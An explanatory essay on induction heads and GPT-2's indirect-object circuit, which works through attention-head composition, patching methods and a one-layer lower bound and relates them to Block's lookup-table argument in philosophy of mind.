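# Induction heads and the indirect-object circuit: internal states that act on other internal states in transformers

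## Lookup tables, internal states and the parts of a transformer

Induction heads and the indirect-object circuit are two mechanisms that researchers have found in transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current large language models. An induction head continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head makes the model more likely to predict B. The indirect-object circuit is a longer chain of components in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The model uses this circuit to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In both mechanisms, an early component computes something about the text and stores the result, which then affects what a later component does.

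That dependence is relevant to an older question in the philosophy of mind about how a system that thinks differs from one that looks up its answers.

### A machine that converses by lookup

Ned Block described the best-known lookup machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), where he argued against the view that intelligence depends only on behaviour. He first made that view as hard to refute as he could. He started from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. In Block's revised version, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

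The set of all strings of sentences that a typist could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because English has finitely many words. Suppose programmers go through this set, keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly, and record them on a machine's tape. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on. In a version that needs fewer strings, the programmers write one reply to each possible opening, then one reply to each possible answer, building a tree whose branches the machine follows.

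Either machine would converse sensibly for an hour, so it is intelligent by the behavioural definition. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun. Block judged the machine just as unintelligent even if a cosmic accident had produced the same tape without programmers, because its information processing would still be of the most elementary sort. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on how the system produces it, a doctrine he called psychologism.

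The obvious objection to Block's lookup table is that nobody could build it. By his rough figures, an hour's conversation takes about 100 sentences, each drawn from some 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful ones, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that the behavioural view is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute it. This answer works against a definition of intelligence, but it gives no reason to suspect that any real system is a lookup table. The number of strings is also a fair reason to doubt that any system with a wide range of behaviour is entirely a lookup table.

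Some dispute the verdict on the machine. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) argues that the table might be an optimised version of an intelligent program. He traces the idea of the machine to a remark by John McCarthy in 1956. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar denies that internal wiring matters to having a mind.

Those who do accept it still need to say what the machine lacks. Block tentatively suggested a "richness" of processing, perhaps connected with applying general principles of learning and problem solving, and wished he could say more. He did not require every mind to work like a human one. Martians with quite different psychological mechanisms could be fully intelligent, since psychologism only requires ruling out at least one way of producing the behaviour. He also mentioned a more definite idea in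 passing, with thanks to the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. Intelligence might plausibly consist in having beliefs, desires and other states that act on each other, so that a change in one, or in sensory input, causes suitable changes in the rest. Block did not use this idea to explain what the string-searching machine lacks.

### Earlier states as causes of later ones

David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson offer a diagnosis of that kind in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their 2007 textbook on the philosophy of mind. (Jackson's earlier essay, *Block's challenge* (1993), appeared in a volume honouring the philosopher D. M. Armstrong, who replied to it there.) The textbook extends the machine from conversation to a whole life. Jones's "Blockhead" twin looks like Jones and carries a chip storing a vast tree, which lists every pattern of stimulation that could reach Jones's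 body over 150 years, together with the response Jones would make. The twin therefore behaves as Jones would in every possible situation, but Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson hold that it has no thoughts.

Their reason is that "later thoughts have to be caused in the right way by earlier ones". Someone who believes that P, and also believes that if P then Q, tends to come to believe Q, and this tendency is part of what makes the second belief a belief that if P then Q. If a brain scientist used a probe to insert the crucial step of a proof into your head, announcing the proof would not be a sign of your intelligence, because your earlier thoughts would not have caused that step.

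The lookup tree has almost no such history. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson call each stored set of possible inputs, with its prepared responses, a node. One node is active at a time. The active node and the input determine which node becomes active next, but they don't affect what that node contains, because its contents were already on the chip when the twin came into existence. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson compare this to a recipe for roast duck that ends by sending the cook to another recipe for the sauce. The duck recipe affects which page the cook turns to, but not the contents of the sauce recipe.

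So the criterion requires more than internal states causing other internal states. A lookup tree does that much, since the node active on one turn helps to cause the node active on the next. It fails the criterion because the content of the later state does not depend on the content of the earlier one. Richer causal dependence is not sufficient for thought either. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson observe that the state of a sundial on Monday is a major cause of its working on Tuesday, and nobody credits sundials with thoughts. The criterion is therefore at most a necessary condition for thought.

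The textbook discusses trains of thought and beliefs that evolve over a person's life, whereas the states that matter in an induction head or the indirect-object circuit follow one another within the single computation that produces the model's next word. The textbook does not apply its criterion at that scale, so using it for these circuits is an extension. The extension is understandable because a system could either store an answer for each whole input or work out intermediate results and use them, and that difference can exist within one computation as well as across a life. This does not settle whether the criterion is a good test of thinking.

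### What a transformer computes

The comparison with a lookup table is hard to avoid for language models because they train on up to trillions of words and word pieces. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner treat memorisation of that text as a null hypothesis that any claim about a model's abilities has to rule out. They think memorisation cannot explain everything the models do. Explaining the rest requires describing the steps between input and output.

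The description below follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "camembert" might become "cam", "emb" and "ert". It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called the embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The stream then passes through a series of layers. In each layer, a set of attention heads and then a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) compute vectors from the stream and add them to it.

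A component reads from the residual stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it only by adding a vector. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier components. Every later component can read what an early head writes, unless a component in between cancels it by writing its negative. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore exchange information in a small part of the stream that other components hardly use.

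Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. For a head at position $i$, the computation runs:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i \qquad k_i = W_K x_i \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

$$h_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$ as the head receives it, after a rescaling step called layer normalisation. Training fixes the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn the stream into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, each with $d$ entries. The query stands for what position $i$ is looking for, the key for what a position offers to be matched against, and the value for what the head will copy from it. $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. A last trained matrix, $W_O$, converts the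 weighted sum of values back to the width of the stream, and $h_i$ is the vector the head adds there. The sums stop at $i$ because these models never read ahead. (Elhage and colleagues write the formula without the division by $\sqrt{d}$, a constant that $W_Q$ can absorb.)

The middle formula is the softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 and exaggerates the differences between them. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, the head puts about 79% of its attention on the first. If the first score rises to 5, that share rises to about 99%. A fairly small change in a query or a key can therefore move almost all of a head's attention from one word to another.

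Queries and keys alone determine where a head attends, and the values and $W_O$ determine what it writes once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply the matrices in pairs. The product $W_Q^{T} W_K$ belongs to what they call the QK circuit, and $W_O W_V$ belongs to the OV circuit. An earlier head can influence a later one through either circuit. A model with one layer of attention heads and no MLPs has no earlier heads, and it reduces to something close to a table of token triples.

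The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (its neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the stream's width. Elhage and colleagues had much less success understanding MLPs than heads and mostly studied models without MLPs, which they called a major weakness of their work.

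After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix to produce one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus a wrong token's, is a convenient measure of how strongly the model favors the correct token. If the logit for "Mary" is 2 higher than the logit for "John", the model assigns "Mary" about 7.4 times the probability of "John", since $e^2 \approx 7.4$.

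### Ablation and activation patching

All the activations in a transformer are computed from the same input tokens, so correlations between its parts are easy to find. Two heads that both respond whenever a name occurs twice could have correlated outputs over thousands of sentences without either affecting the other.

The same problem affects the usual ways of reading a network's internals. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some feature of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this with throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond makes no use of it. Maps of where heads attend are also weak evidence of what a model uses, since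 researchers have switched off many heads in trained models with little visible effect.

Millière and Buckner use the philosopher James Woodward's standard of causation. X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while everything else in the system stays fixed. Neuroscientists can only approximate such an intervention, but in an artificial network an experimenter can pause the computation, overwrite one vector without changing any others, and resume.

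The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component's contribution. Different methods of ablation can give different results. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. This may give later components inputs unlike those they received in training, so performance may collapse for reasons unrelated to the missing information. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs instead, which keeps whatever is constant and removes whatever varies from one text to the next. The average may still be a vector that no actual text produces. Resampled ablation uses the component's output on another text, chosen at random. This vector is realistic, but it carries information from the other text, which can cause errors in later components.

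With any of these, a drop in performance shows that the model was using the component, but not what it was using it for. Components often carry several kinds of information, and one kind is often spread over many components, so removing a single component may take away too much or too little.

Activation patching is more discriminating. Millière and Buckner illustrate it with two prompts. The experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its internal activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", and the model answers "Berlin". In a third run, the experimenter uses the Germany prompt again but replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the France run. If the probability of "Paris" rises, or the logit difference between "Paris" and "Berlin" shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that affects the answer. Repeating this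 for each component shows which ones carry the relevant information.

Patching the French activation into the German run tests whether it is enough to bring "Paris" back when the rest of the computation is about Germany. The reverse patch, which puts the German activation into the French run, tests whether the model can still get to "Paris" without the French activation. The results can differ when two components carry the same information, because either may be enough while neither is needed.

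In its basic form, the method also lets the inserted activation affect everything that comes after it, so an effect on the answer doesn't show which later components passed it on. A refinement called path patching addresses this by confining the change to chosen routes.

### Four questions about a link between two states

Suppose researchers report that an early head sends information to a later head, which acts on it. We need to answer four questions to decide whether one internal state is causing another in a sense that would interest Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson.

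1. Does changing the earlier state change the later one along a direct route? Altering an early head alters the input to every layer above it, so the later head may change only because something in between did. Woodward's definition asks for everything else to stay fixed, and a good experiment comes as close to that as it can.

2. Does the content of the earlier state, and not just its presence, fix the change? If a later head stops working when an early one is gone, the later head needed something from it, perhaps no more than a signal to switch on. Inserting different content is a better test. If the early head's output encodes "John", and an experimenter replaces it with one that encodes "Mary", the later head should now behave as though the text had said "Mary", even though it did not. This is the question on which the lookup tree fails.

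3. Does the link hold across inputs? A store of separate answers could reproduce any single result, or any short list of them. Evidence from one sentence, or from one sentence pattern with the names swapped, supports a claim about that pattern. A mechanism that uses intermediate results should go on working with words and arrangements that the experimenters did not use to find it, including random ones.

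4. Can it be separated from parallel routes and other components? Every component adds to the same stream, so several heads may supply the same information at once, and a later component may change its output to make up for one that an experimenter has removed. A real link can then look weak under ablation. The opposite error is possible as well: researchers may credit one pair of heads with an effect that a dozen components share.

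## Three ways one attention head can feed another

In a transformer with a single layer of attention heads and no MLPs, no head receives another head's output, so none of those four questions arises. Elhage and colleagues studied such models before two-layer models, and comparing the two shows what links between heads add.

### One layer as a compressed table

A model with no layers multiplies the current token's embedding by the unembedding matrix. The product of the embedding and unembedding matrices, $W_U W_E$, has one entry for each pair of tokens. At best, these entries approximate how often one token directly follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

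A layer of heads lets earlier tokens contribute. Let $t_i$ be a vector with a 1 in the place of the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Leaving out layer normalisation and position, the logits at $i$ are

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j$$

where $W^h_{OV}$ is head $h$'s product $W_O W_V$. The attention weight $A^h_{ij}$ depends on the token at $i$ (the destination) and the token at $j$ (the source). The matrix product after it gives the effect of the source token on the logit of every possible next token (the output). Elhage and colleagues call such a triple of source, destination and output a skip-trigram, because other words may stand between the source and the destination. One of their examples is "Israel", then later "K", which raises the logit of "nes", since the model's tokens split "Knesset" into pieces. Most heads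 do something simpler. By the test Elhage and colleagues used, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying, which means that they raised the probability of whatever token they attended to.

Elhage and colleagues describe the one-layer model as "a compressed Chinese room", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing the language. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's table of source and output tokens has about 2.5 billion entries. They compare their understanding of the model to understanding a big database, where it is clear what a query does but nobody could hold all the contents in mind. They also call one-layer models "look-up tables of skip-trigrams", using "lookup table" more loosely than Block does. Block's machine stores a reply for each whole conversation, while the one-layer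 model stores adjustments for triples of tokens and adds them up, so it can respond to texts that nobody listed.

The compression causes a characteristic error. A head does not store a separate number for each triple. It stores one table for source and destination (through its queries and keys) and another for source and output (through its values), and it multiplies the two:

$$f(a, b, c) = f_1(a, b)\, f_2(a, c)$$

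Suppose a head helps predict the last word of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It puts half its attention on "keep" from both "in" and "at", and full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the logits of "mind" and "bay". Both phrases then gain 2, but so do "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The head cannot raise the two good phrases without the two bad ones, because attending to "keep" raises the same words from either preposition. A table with a separate entry for each triple would avoid this error. Another head, or the direct term $W_U W_E$, can offset the error, and Elhage and colleagues think the factored form, which separates where a head attends from what it outputs, is probably a good tradeoff for the model overall. They found many such errors in their models' weights.

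However, a one-layer model is not exactly a sum of skip-trigrams. The softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so more attention to one token means less to others, and Elhage and colleagues note that the weight technically depends on all the candidate sources. For example, suppose each text consists of A or B, then C or D, then Q. The next token is T after "A C Q" and "B D Q", and F after "A D Q" and "B C Q". No sum of separate contributions from the earlier tokens can get all four right. To get the first two right, the contributions of A and C would have to favour T, and so would those of B and D, so the sum of all four would favour T. To get the other two right, the same sum would have to favour F. Two attention heads in one layer can solve the problem. One head attends almost entirely to B when B is present and writes nothing; when B is absent, it attends to C or D, and writes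 T for C and F for D. The other does the same with A in place of B and the outputs swapped. So earlier tokens can interact a little even in a single layer, although no head acts on the output of another.

### Keys, queries and values

A head in the second layer computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that already contains the first layer's outputs, so an earlier head can affect it in three ways:

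- In K-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys and changes what a position offers for matching.
- In Q-composition, the earlier output enters the queries and changes what the current position is looking for.
- In V-composition, the earlier output enters the values and changes what the later head copies from a position once it attends there.

Expanding the residual stream shows where each kind comes from. Let $e_i$ be the embedding at position $i$, and take a first layer with only one head, with attention pattern $A^1$. It writes

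$$u_i = \sum_{m \le i} A^1_{im}\, W^1_{OV}\, e_m$$

so the stream at $i$ is now $e_i + u_i$. A second-layer head scores position $j$ from position $i$ by multiplying the query at $i$ by the key at $j$. With $W_{QK}$ for that head's product $W_Q^T W_K$, the score before the softmax is

$$s_{ij} = (e_i + u_i)^T\, W_{QK}\, (e_j + u_j)$$

$$= \underbrace{e_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{tokens only}} + \underbrace{e_i^T W_{QK}\, u_j}_{\text{K-composition}} + \underbrace{u_i^T W_{QK}\, e_j}_{\text{Q-composition}} + \underbrace{u_i^T W_{QK}\, u_j}_{\text{both}}$$

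In a one-layer model, the attention score depends only on the two tokens. When the first layer has 12 heads, a second-layer head's score has 169 terms: one uses only tokens, 12 are K-composition, 12 are Q-composition, and 144 have a first-layer head's output in both the query and the key. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) shows that the term in which the same earlier head enters both the keys and the queries adds no independent channel, because the K- and Q-composition channels limit its size.

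The K-composition term allows comparisons that a single layer cannot make directly. If the first-layer head always attends to the previous position, then $u_j$ is $W^1_{OV}\, e_{j-1}$, and the term becomes $e_i^T W_{QK} W^1_{OV}\, e_{j-1}$. The second-layer head can then match the current token against the token before $j$ while copying from $j$ itself. An induction head uses this to find what followed an earlier occurrence of a token.

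### Why V-composed heads merge into one

V-composition leaves the score alone and changes what the later head writes. If that head has pattern $A^2$, the part of its output that comes from $u$ is

$$\sum_{j} A^2_{ij}\, W^2_{OV}\, u_j = \sum_{m} \left(A^2 A^1\right)_{im} \left(W^2_{OV} W^1_{OV}\right) e_m$$

The right-hand side has the same form as the output of a single head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head. Two heads that each attend one position back make a virtual head that attends two positions back. Elhage and colleagues suggest this may be why they often saw heads that attend one position back but never saw a real head that attends two back.

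The merger depends on holding the attention patterns fixed. Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once to record every pattern, then running it again with those patterns instead of computing new ones. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens (again leaving out layer normalisation), so the matrices along any chain of values can be multiplied into one.

K- and Q-composition do not merge in this way because the earlier head acts by changing the later head's attention pattern. Freezing that pattern removes the effect. The change also passes through the nonlinear softmax. Once an earlier head's output has raised one position's score far above the others, doubling that output hardly changes where the later head attends. In V-composition with fixed patterns, doubling the earlier head's output doubles its contribution to the result.

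This affects whether we should count one internal state or two. In V-composition, an experimenter can overwrite the vector $u_j$ and change the output, so $u_j$ meets Woodward's standard for a cause. But on a given text, a single head with the combined attention pattern and the combined matrix would write the same output with no intermediate vector at $j$. This remains true if the token that the earlier head copied changes, as long as the attention patterns stay the same, because the combined matrix applies to whatever token is there. Counting $u_j$ as a separate state therefore describes how the model is built more than it describes the steps the task needs.

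With K- or Q-composition, the earlier head's output vector determines which token's information the later head passes on. A merged head with a fixed attention pattern would therefore give wrong results once that output changed enough to move the later head's attention. This makes K- and Q-composition better candidates for one state acting on another. The content of the earlier state also matters here, which is the subject of the second of the four questions.

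Given where two heads attend, V-composition lets one virtual head describe how they move information together, but each head's attention pattern still has to be computed. The product of the two patterns may be one that no single head could produce from the tokens. Elhage and colleagues give the example of attending to "the subject of the previous clause", which could combine a head that finds the previous clause with one that finds a subject.

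They also tested how much virtual heads matter in a trained two-layer model by ablating paths instead of components. They first ran the model and saved all its attention patterns. On the second run, they forced those patterns, saved each head's output and added zeros to the stream in its place, which left only the direct path from the current token to the logits. On the third run, they added the saved outputs, which restored the paths through one head but not two. Repeating the step restored the longer paths. The differences in loss (the model's average prediction error) between runs give the contribution of each length of path. Because the attention patterns stayed fixed, K- and Q-composition kept their full effect, and the ablation removed only V-composition. The paths through two heads contributed little.

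Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, because the number of pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers. GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. Its indirect-object circuit uses V-composition. According to *Talking Heads* (2024), a head that detects repeated names feeds the values of an inhibition head, which feeds the queries of a name-mover head. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head feeds the keys of the induction head, so the two circuits in this report together contain all three kinds of link.

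### Measuring composition from the weights

The algebra suggests a way to look for links without running the model. An earlier head can affect a later one strongly only if the later head reads from directions of the residual stream that the earlier one writes to. Elhage and colleagues measure this with what later papers call the composition score:

$$C = \frac{\lVert R\, W^1_{OV} \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W^1_{OV} \rVert_F}$$

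$\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The matrix $R$ is the later head's $W_{QK}$ for K-composition, the transpose of $W_{QK}$ for Q-composition, and the later head's $W_{OV}$ for V-composition. The score is 0 if the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes. It can reach 1 only if each head uses a single direction and the two directions coincide. Wang shows that randomly rotating one head's matrix gives an average $C^2$ of exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, a typical chance score is therefore about 0.036.

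When Elhage and colleagues first plotted these scores for their two-layer model, the only substantial composition was K-composition between one first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, which were the induction heads. Chris Olah, a co-author, later reported that the result looked this clean partly because of a bug in their software.

The score for K-composition needs the norm of the product $W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V$, with the first two matrices from the later head and the last two from the earlier one. To save time, the software moved a matrix from one end of the product to the other. That is allowed when computing a trace (the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries), but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if

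$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

then $AB$ is zero and has norm 0, while $BA$ equals $A$ and has norm 1. The software had in effect measured how far the later head's query draws on the same subspace that the earlier head moves information into. An induction head and a previous-token head match in just this way, so their link stood out and other kinds of composition largely disappeared.

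In the corrected plot, K-composition with the previous-token head is as important as before, but there is more composition elsewhere. Mainly, two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug affected only one diagram, not the algebra or the path ablation, but it made the model look simpler than it was. The fourth question, whether a link can be separated from parallel routes, is harder to answer for an induction head with two sources than for one with a single source.

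In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) give two reasons for caution about the composition score. It gives extra weight to the directions in which a matrix is largest, and it changes substantially depending on how the weights are preprocessed. Their alternative, the projection kernel, compares only the subspaces that two heads read and write, whatever the size of the weights. They tried both measures on another two-layer attention-only model, which had two previous-token heads. The kernel picked out the links from both to the strongest induction head, while the composition score clearly showed only one. In GPT-2 small the two measures agree well over all pairs of heads (rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89), but among pairs in the top 3% on either measure the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19.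 Some of that drop comes from selecting pairs that are high on at least one measure, but the two measures still pick out quite different top pairs, and those are the ones a researcher looking for circuits would examine first.

Wang computed the score for every pair of heads in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs score well above chance for K-composition and 61% for Q-composition. For V-composition, only 25% score well above chance, and 65% score well below it. In all seven models, more pairs score below chance than above it for V-composition, and Wang does not settle why. This fits what Elhage and colleagues found in their small models, but a low score does not show that a V-composition link is unimportant. *Talking Heads* found that the V-composition and Q-composition links it studied in GPT-2 small's name circuit use only one or two dimensions of the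 residual stream. Because the score averages over all the directions two heads use, a link that uses so few could matter a great deal to a task and hardly raise the score.

A high score shows that a channel exists in the weights, but not that the model uses it on a given text. In Wang's results for GPT-2 small, the previous-token head in layer 4 (head 11, counting from 0) has the highest K-composition score of any earlier head with each of the model's five induction heads. That makes it the obvious place to intervene, but an intervention is still needed to show that the link is causal.

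### What the same task costs in one layer

The algebra shows that two heads linked by K-composition do not merge into one head with a fixed pattern, but it doesn't show whether a differently designed single layer could do the same job. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove a lower bound on the size of such a layer.

In their version of the task, the model must output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if there was none. After "b a e b c a b e b d e a", for example, the right output is "b", since the previous "a" came just before a "b". Let $h$ be the number of heads in the layer, $m$ the embedding dimension and $p$ the number of bits of precision in the model's numbers. The theorem states that if a one-layer transformer solves the task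 for sequences of length $n$ over an alphabet of three symbols, then

$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

which means that the product $hmp$ must be at least some constant times $n$ once $n$ is large. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and a precision that grows only as $\log n$, provided the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols. The one-layer requirement is thus exponentially larger.

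The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending a message. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$ and wants to know $f_{i^*}$. Alice doesn't know Bob's number and may send him only one message. That message must be at least $k$ bits long. If it were shorter, two different strings would produce the same message, and Bob would get the wrong answer for one of them if he asked about a position where they differ.

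Now suppose a one-layer transformer solves the induction task. Alice and Bob form the sequence

$$e_1,\ f_1,\ e_2,\ f_2,\ \dots,\ e_k,\ f_k,\ ?$$

in which Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to "?" and every other $e_i$ to 0. The last token is "?", and its only earlier occurrence is just before $f_{i^*}$, so the transformer's final output is the bit Bob wants. Each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all positions. The numerator and denominator of that average are both sums, and each sum splits into a part that depends only on Alice's tokens and a part that Bob can compute. Alice can send her part as one averaged vector and one number. That takes about $mp$ bits for each head, or $C\,hmp$ bits in total for some constant $C$. Bob adds his part and reads off the answer. Since Alice must send at least $k$ bits, and $n = 2k + 1$,

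$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

This argument fails for two layers because of composition. A first-layer head can copy each $e_i$ into the stream at the position of $f_i$. The keys at Alice's positions in the second layer then depend on Bob's tokens, so she can no longer compute her part of the sum without knowing them.

Sanford and colleagues' bound holds for any functions that produce the queries, keys and values, and for any function that turns the result into an output, so adding a large MLP after the heads would not help. The theorem does not make a one-layer solution impossible, but it requires the layer to be large when the input is long. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer and a width of 768. With 32-bit numbers, $hmp$ is about 295,000, while the model reads at most 1,024 tokens. The theorem therefore does not rule out a single layer of that size solving the task at GPT-2's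 full input length.

The theorem does not establish whether training would find such a solution. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues (2023), who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on a version of the task but could train two-layer ones. The theorem also concerns only models that are right on every sequence, and a small one-layer model can be right on some. Elhage and colleagues saw this in one-layer models with names such as "Ralph", which is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" without one. From "R", a head attended back to an earlier "Ralph" and predicted "alph". The head relies on stored associations for that particular word, although the result looks like induction.

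## How a previous-token head and an induction head complete a repeated pattern

GPT-2 tends to continue the token "N" on its own with "athan" or "ancy", because these pieces often complete names in ordinary text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses this prompt to introduce induction. The tokenizer splits "Nathan" into "N" and "athan", so the prompt has the form A B ... A, and the model completes it with B.

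*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logits of the tokens it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, the head can't succeed by copying words that often follow the current word in ordinary text. The definition doesn't specify how the head finds the right token.

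### The two steps

To predict B after the second A, the model must use the fact that A came just before B. At the start of the computation, however, the residual stream at B holds no information about A, and the stream at the second A holds none about B, so a first-layer head has nothing to match between the two positions. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) gives this missing information as the reason the task needs two layers.

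A previous-token head attends from every position to the one just before it, and its OV circuit copies the identity of the token there. When B follows A, the head adds a vector, or label, that encodes A at B's position. It adds a label at every position, whether or not the copied token recurs.

The label has to stay separate from B's own embedding. If the head wrote A's ordinary embedding into the stream at B, the result would be A + B, the same sum as at an A that followed a B, and the order would be lost. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports that previous-token heads in his two-layer models copy the information into a new subspace. The induction head's QK circuit then maps it back to the usual token embedding.

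At the second A, the induction head computes its query from the current token and its keys from the labels. The label at B matches the query, so the head attends to B. Its OV circuit reads B's own embedding, not the label, and raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues describe the keys as shifted one token back, so that a search for A ends at the token after A.

If the next token is B, the same two heads predict the token that followed B the first time. A model can therefore repeat a whole passage, such as "sat on the mat" after a second "The cat".

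The previous-token head needs position information to identify the token just before the current one. Some models supply this information by adding a position vector to the embeddings, or to the stream just before a head computes its queries and keys. Others use rotary attention, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) shows that a transformer can do without any such scheme if it has a third layer, which computes each token's position from a marker at the start of the text.

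### An example by hand

Take the sequence A B C A, and let a one-hot vector stand for each token, with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. The stream at position $j$ has a token part $t_j$ and a label part $\ell_j$. The previous-token head sets $\ell_j = t_{j-1}$. The first A has no predecessor, so we leave its label empty. The induction head's score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

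$$s_{ij} = 5\,(t_i \cdot \ell_j)$$

which is 5 if the label at $j$ matches the token at $i$, and 0 otherwise. From the last A, only B has a matching label, so the attention on B is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 3} = \frac{148.4}{151.4} \approx 0.98$$

The table gives the attention from the last A in this case and after two changes to the labels.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
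| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Label | none | A | B | C |
| Score | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention | 0.007 | 0.980 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Attention with all labels erased | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Attention with the labels at B and C swapped | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.980 | 0.007 |

The head copies the token part of each position in proportion to its attention. With the labels in place, its output is 0.98 for B, 0.013 for A and 0.007 for C, so the model predicts B.

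Erasing the labels makes every score 0 and spreads the attention evenly. The output is then 0.5 for A and 0.25 each for B and C, and A is highest only because it occurs twice. The tokens and weights haven't changed, and in this model the labels can affect the output only through the induction head's keys, so changing the earlier state directly changes the later one. But the result would be the same if any label at B were enough to attract attention there.

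Swapping the labels at B and C tests whether the induction head depends on what the labels encode. C now carries the label A, so the head attends to C as if A had come just before it, and the model predicts C although C never follows A in the text. Both positions still have labels and only their content has changed, so the prediction depends on that content. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson found this dependence missing from the lookup tree.

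Neither change shows whether the link holds for other inputs, so we also have to change the tokens. If the sequence is X Y Z X, the arithmetic is the same and the model predicts Y. The example generalises in this way by design, because its rule for the scores treats all tokens alike, but a trained model's weights might not. The example also has only one route, so it can't show whether a link can be separated from parallel routes. In a small trained model, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that induction heads used more than this minimal path.

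Trained heads also differ from the example when nothing matches. The induction heads that Elhage and colleagues studied attend to a special token at the start of the text instead of spreading their attention evenly. The value vector at such a token is small, so the head copies little from it. Erasing the labels in a trained model would therefore probably leave the head with little output rather than make it count tokens.

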